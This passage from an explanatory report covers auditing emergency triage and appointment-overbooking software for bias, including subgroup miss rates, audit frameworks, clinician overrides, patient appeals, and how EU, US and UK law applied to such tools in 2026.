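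7. Track staff load, including overtime, missed breaks and time spent checking the software. The audit's own hours belong in this count.
8. Set in advance the result that would stop the tool, and name the person who can stop it. The hospital should settle this before the silent run, because a team that has spent a year installing a tool may find reasons to excuse a bad result.

A silent run can't show how staff will respond to the advice or whether patients who wait longer will leave. Those effects appear only after launch, when a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Alamoudi and colleagues recommend randomised trials or controlled interrupted time series, which compare the trend at sites that introduce a tool with the trend at similar sites that don't. Because a bad winter or a national staff shortage affects both groups, the comparison helps separate its effects from the tool's.

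A language model needs an extra test before launch, because irrelevant words in a patient's note can change its answer. Aljohani and colleagues used a counterfactual method, adding one phrase at a time to the same note, which takes few enough resources for a hospital to repeat. They also checked whether different phrases moved the same cases to the same wrong triage level. If different phrases do this, the hospital should investigate why the model's answer changes so easily in those cases, since removing one phrase from the notes won't solve the problem.

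### Missed patients in four groups

Alamoudi and colleagues invented the counts in this example of the fourth step to show how an English general practice might report its results. The ranges, calculated here with a standard formula (Wilson's), would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples.

| Group | Urgent patients | Missed by the software | Share missed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
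| White, least deprived | 200 | 20 | 10% | 7–15% |
| White, most deprived | 180 | 30 | 17% | 12–23% |
| Minority ethnicity, least deprived | 90 | 20 | 22% | 15–32% |
| Minority ethnicity, most deprived | 80 | 25 | 31% | 22–42% |

Alamoudi and colleagues suggest investigating when any two groups differ by more than 5 percentage points, or when the software misses more than 20% of urgent patients in any group. Overall, the software misses 95 of 550 patients, or 17%, which looks acceptable. Comparing patients by ethnicity alone gives rates of 13% and 26%. Only splitting them by both ethnicity and deprivation shows the group in which it misses 31%.

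For that group, the whole range is above 20%, so chance is a poor explanation. The range for less deprived minority patients includes 20%, so the practice can't tell whether the software meets the limit for them. It needs more data before it accepts or rejects the tool. If a group had only 16 urgent patients and the software missed 5 of them, the share missed would still be 31%, but the range would run from 14% to 56%.

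The 5-point limit is also too sensitive for small groups. Suppose the software misses 20% of urgent patients in each of two groups, and the audit includes 80 urgent patients from each. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5 points over a third of the time. The audit would need about 1,100 urgent patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between miss rates of 20% and 25%. If 2.5% of visits involve critical illness, that means about 44,000 visits per group. Many hospitals would have to pool their data. Alamoudi and colleagues advise treating results for such combined groups as exploratory unless they come from large studies at several sites.

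A gap of 5 points is therefore a reasonable trigger for investigating a tool but a poor one for switching it off. A hospital could stop the tool if a group's whole range lies above 20%, but only if the alternative rule does better. If nurses working alone miss 40% of the most deprived minority patients, going back to nurses alone would make things worse. The hospital can use the silent run to make that comparison. It can also recalibrate the tool or restrict its use, which are two of the options short of removal in the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

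### Published frameworks

Hospitals can build on existing audit methods. A group at Chicago Booth that included Obermeyer published the Algorithmic Bias Playbook in 2021, and Liu, Glocker and colleagues published *The medical algorithmic audit* in 2022. The Health AI Partnership, a collaboration that includes several American health systems, released HEAAL (Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle) in 2024. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued joint guidance on responsible use.

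| Framework | What it asks for | What it largely leaves to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Medical algorithmic audit | A map of the tool's place in care, a list of ways it could fail, and tests for errors, subgroup differences and difficult inputs | Patients who never reach the tool, and staff load |
| Algorithmic Bias Playbook | An inventory of algorithms, a comparison of what each should predict with what it does predict, and repair or withdrawal of biased ones | Waiting times, overrides and staff load |
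| HEAAL | Checks on accountability, fairness, fitness for purpose, reliability and transparency, from choosing a problem to retiring the tool | The size of gap that should stop the tool |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias assessment and training | Specific tests and limits |

The medical algorithmic audit suits an emergency model best because it starts from possible harms. Using a method from engineering, the team lists each possible failure, such as ranking a torn aorta at level 4 because the patient's pulse is normal, and considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do and whether anybody would notice. HEAAL is the most thorough on equity, but its 37 procedures for a tool already in use, or 34 for a new one, are a lot for a small clinic.

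For scheduling software, the Playbook is the better place to start. Its inventory can include a no-show model that nobody thinks of as clinical. Its comparison of the ideal prediction with the actual one is also useful. A clinic that wants to fill empty slots needs to predict the chance of absence, but one deciding whom to offer a taxi needs to predict who would come only if offered one.

All four frameworks are for auditing the tool rather than the queue. A hospital could follow any of them closely and still not learn which patients wait longer because others have moved forward. That is why an alternative rule is named at the start.

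### Audits that changed a queue

The clearest American example concerns printed triage rules, the crisis standards of care that states had during the COVID-19 pandemic for deciding who would get scarce treatment. The civil rights office of the US health department (HHS) investigated complaints that some of these standards discriminated against disabled and older people. For instance, a flowchart could rank a patient by her likely response to treatment without assessing her individually or allowing for the extra time a disabled person might need to respond. According to HHS, six states revised their standards. Utah had done so by August 2020.

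A change to US kidney transplant lists also compensated people for time already lost. Laboratories had used an equation for kidney function that adjusted the result for Black patients. HHS explains that this adjustment meant a Black patient needed more advanced kidney failure to qualify for the same care. In January 2023 the US transplant network announced that its board had approved a correction to the waiting times of candidates affected by the equation. Most audits end with a better rule for future patients, but a hospital that finds it has ranked a group too low could also check its current waiting list for people who joined late because of the error.

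Two other reviews had more mixed results, and they show that managers and politicians still decide what to do with an audit's evidence. UCSF's review of its vendor's model led it to use the predictions to offer patients help instead of overbooking their appointments. The panel that examined Auckland's Equity Adjustor recommended keeping it, with conditions, but Health New Zealand dropped it.

Comparable cases of AI models used daily in emergency triage are hard to find. This may be because such models are new, or because hospitals that find a problem fix it without publishing.

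### Who can override the software

A clinician's final say over ranking protects a patient only if the clinician notices the error and can act on it. Hospitals often cite this final say when concerns are raised, but many nurses in the union survey said they couldn't change predictive scores. Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination* reports that HHS received similar complaints.

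Checking also takes time. Suppose a triage nurse spends five minutes on each patient and so sees 12 an hour. If checking the software's recommendation properly takes one more minute, she sees 10. When 12 patients arrive every hour, the line for triage grows by two an hour unless she stops checking. If she stops, she will override fewer recommendations, and her manager may conclude from the log that the software has improved. A second nurse could test whether it has by triaging a random sample of patients without seeing the recommendation.

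Alamoudi and colleagues recommend that the software show staff a few main reasons for each recommendation and how uncertain it is, and require a person to decide in high-risk borderline cases. They warn that a poorly designed explanation can make clinicians rely on the software too much. Even a good explanation may not help a patient who looks well and has a low score, because neither the patient's appearance nor the score gives the nurse a reason to look again.

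An overbooking model may leave nobody in a position to object. The program can build the timetable before anyone meets the patient, and the clerk who confirms the appointment may not know that two people share the slot. A clinic could let clerks move patients for whom a long wait would be especially hard, such as someone with hospital transport booked for a fixed time.

### What patients know and can contest

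Patients at a triage desk at least know that a nurse has ranked them, but patients predicted to be at high risk of missing an appointment usually don't know that the prediction exists, so they can't dispute it.

Many commenters on the 2024 HHS rule on decision tools asked HHS to make hospitals tell patients about the tools, since patients otherwise wouldn't know whether anyone had broken the rule. HHS refused, citing the cost and how often hospitals change their tools, but called disclosure a best practice. Patients can request their medical records, but these will mention the tool only if staff wrote it down. The cost argument is reasonable for a notice that lists every model and its training data. It is much weaker for a waiting-room sign saying that software helps set the order and that anyone who feels worse can ask a nurse to reassess them, because the sign wouldn't need to change with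 the software.

An appeal has to suit the speed of the queue. Someone with chest pain needs a nurse to reassess her within minutes, so a complaints procedure is too slow to help her. If a clinic slot is shared, the clinic could tell the patient when she books and offer her a later slot that she wouldn't have to share. The endoscopy clinic in Los Angeles did something similar with its volunteers.

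Appeals also create inequity, because confident patients who speak the local language will use them most. A hospital should therefore reassess people who have waited a long time, even if they haven't requested a review. It can use the log to check who requested a review and whose priority changed as a result.

### Two systems under three bodies of law

Suppose a hospital uses one model to rank emergency patients and another to decide who shares a clinic slot. This is broadly their legal position in December 2026.

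| Law | Emergency triage model | Overbooking model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Probably don't apply |
| EU and UK medical device law | Usually applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| US rule on patient care decision support tools | Applies | Doesn't apply if the scheduling is unrelated to clinical decisions |
| US ban on discrimination in health programmes | Applies | Applies |
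| UK Equality Act | Applies | Applies |

The duties to test a system mostly don't cover the overbooking model, but the general bans on discrimination still do. A hospital can therefore break the law by using such a model even if it never had a specific duty to check it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and Annex III lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. But the Act doesn't allow that argument for systems that profile individuals, and predicting a patient's health from her personal data appears to be profiling.

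These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026. A triage model can be both a listed use and a medical device. The wording of the Omnibus suggests that the earlier date applies in that case, but isn't explicit.

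Once the duties apply, the provider will have to manage risks, examine its data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. The hospital will have to tell patients that it uses the system and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, but none of the duties sets a minimum time for a nurse to check each recommendation. Public hospitals will also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Patients will be able to ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

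A system is also exempt from the high-risk duties if its provider puts it on the market before they apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type of system, including copies sold later, so a private hospital could buy a triage model in 2029 and stay outside the duties if the vendor had sold the same model unchanged since 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

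Some duties already apply. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, so a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms must make clear that it is AI. Hospitals must also take steps to help their staff understand AI, although the Omnibus removed any need to guarantee a particular level of understanding. Medical device law requires outside assessment of much diagnostic software. The Act also applies to vendors outside the EU that sell into it, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

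Annex III covers emergency triage, which the overbooking model doesn't do. It also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care, or to reduce those services. A patient could argue that half a slot is a reduced service, but the argument looks weak because she remains eligible for care and still has an appointment. The Omnibus also made it harder to class the model as a safety component, by excluding AI used solely for "service efficiency". The exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health. A program that overbooks chemotherapy sessions might come closer to meeting that condition than one that overbooks routine eye tests.

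A hospital in the EU may still test the overbooking model for bias. Since July 2026 the AI Act has let organisations process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, where strictly necessary and under safeguards, even for systems that aren't high-risk. The article that allows this creates no duty to test. Organisations must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, which may make yearly comparisons awkward. The EU's Race Equality Directive covers indirect discrimination in health care, so it may apply if tests show that the model gives one ethnic group worse slots, whatever the model's status under the AI Act.

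### Section 1557 in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include anything from a neural network to a paper flowchart used to support clinical decisions. The rule therefore covers both the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) and the software that might replace it.

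The rule prohibits a hospital from discriminating through its use of such a tool. The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These last two duties have applied since May 2025. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but HHS (2026) confirmed that the other provisions remain in force.

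What counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources. HHS would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than of a small practice. It also considers whether the hospital changed the tool, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. HHS declined to require any particular remedy, such as staff training or annual reports.

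An emergency triage model clearly falls under the rule, but the duty to identify tools has a large gap. A hospital would have to identify TriageGO because it uses age and sex, though HHS accepts that age often has a sound clinical purpose and may need little further work. TriageGO doesn't use race as an input, and hospitals don't have to identify every tool that measures race only indirectly. A hospital could therefore meet this duty without comparing undertriage between Black and white patients. The general ban on discrimination still covers discrimination by proxy, and HHS advises caution with tools known to use indirect measures of race.

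HHS cites research in which pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin, more often overestimated oxygen levels in patients from minority groups. If a patient's true level is 90% but the clip shows 93%, the reading stays above ESI's 92% limit, so the nurse gets no prompt to reconsider, and a model that uses the same reading underestimates the risk. This can happen even if neither ESI nor the model uses race. Since HHS describes the problem in the rule's preamble, a hospital would find it hard to claim it couldn't have known.

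The main exclusion is for patient scheduling, but HHS wrote that it applies only when the scheduling is "unrelated to clinical decision-making affecting patient care". *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists scheduling as excluded without that condition, so a hospital that relied on it might exempt systems that the rule covers. The rule probably doesn't cover an overbooking model based only on attendance, but it probably does cover a program that also takes into account how urgently each patient needs a scan. Coverage is less clear if the program is based only on attendance but doctors routinely shorten examinations when both patients booked into a slot come.

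HHS asked for comments on whether to extend the rule to scheduling and billing algorithms, according to Fierce Healthcare. National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out that many health care tools fall outside the definition. For now, the duties to identify and reduce risks do not apply to the overbooking model, but Section 1557 itself does, because it covers the whole health programme.

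In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing civil rights law against practices that have unequal effects without unequal treatment. If an audit finds only that Black patients wait longer in shared slots, a regulator may not force the hospital to act, but the hospital still has an ethical reason to do so.

The law may also restrict which remedies a clinic can use. HHS permits programmes to reduce health disparities only if they don't discriminate by race, and suggests using social circumstances or other measures instead of race. An American clinic that adopted the race-aware objective for overbooking would therefore be taking a legal risk, because the objective takes patients' race into account. A lottery for shared slots avoids this problem because it uses neither race nor attendance.

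### Device and equality law in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or monitoring. An emergency triage model that estimates a patient's risk of critical illness will usually qualify. The manufacturer must then show that the model is safe and performs as intended. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. The regulations do not explicitly require that the share of urgent patients a model misses be the same across ethnic groups.

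An overbooking model probably falls outside medical device law, because predicting attendance isn't a medical purpose. The same may be true of software that only sorts online requests into administrative and clinical ones. A tool that advises patients to go to a pharmacy instead of a GP is harder to exempt, because it assesses their symptoms.

The Equality Act 2010 covers both models in Great Britain. It bans indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule applied to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Filling empty slots is a legitimate aim, but whether overbooking by attendance record is proportionate would depend on the alternatives. If the model is weak and a lottery would do nearly as well, the clinic would struggle to justify giving the longest waits to one group. The Act also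 requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which could include a longer appointment or a way to ask for care without an app.

Public bodies also have a duty under section 149 to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty requires them to check how their decisions might affect equality, but it doesn't dictate a result. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached it by using facial recognition software without doing enough to check for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court didn't accept this as an excuse. The claimant didn't have to prove that the software was biased. An NHS trust could breach the duty in the same way if it starts overbooking with a vendor's no-show model without first checking which patients would share the slots.
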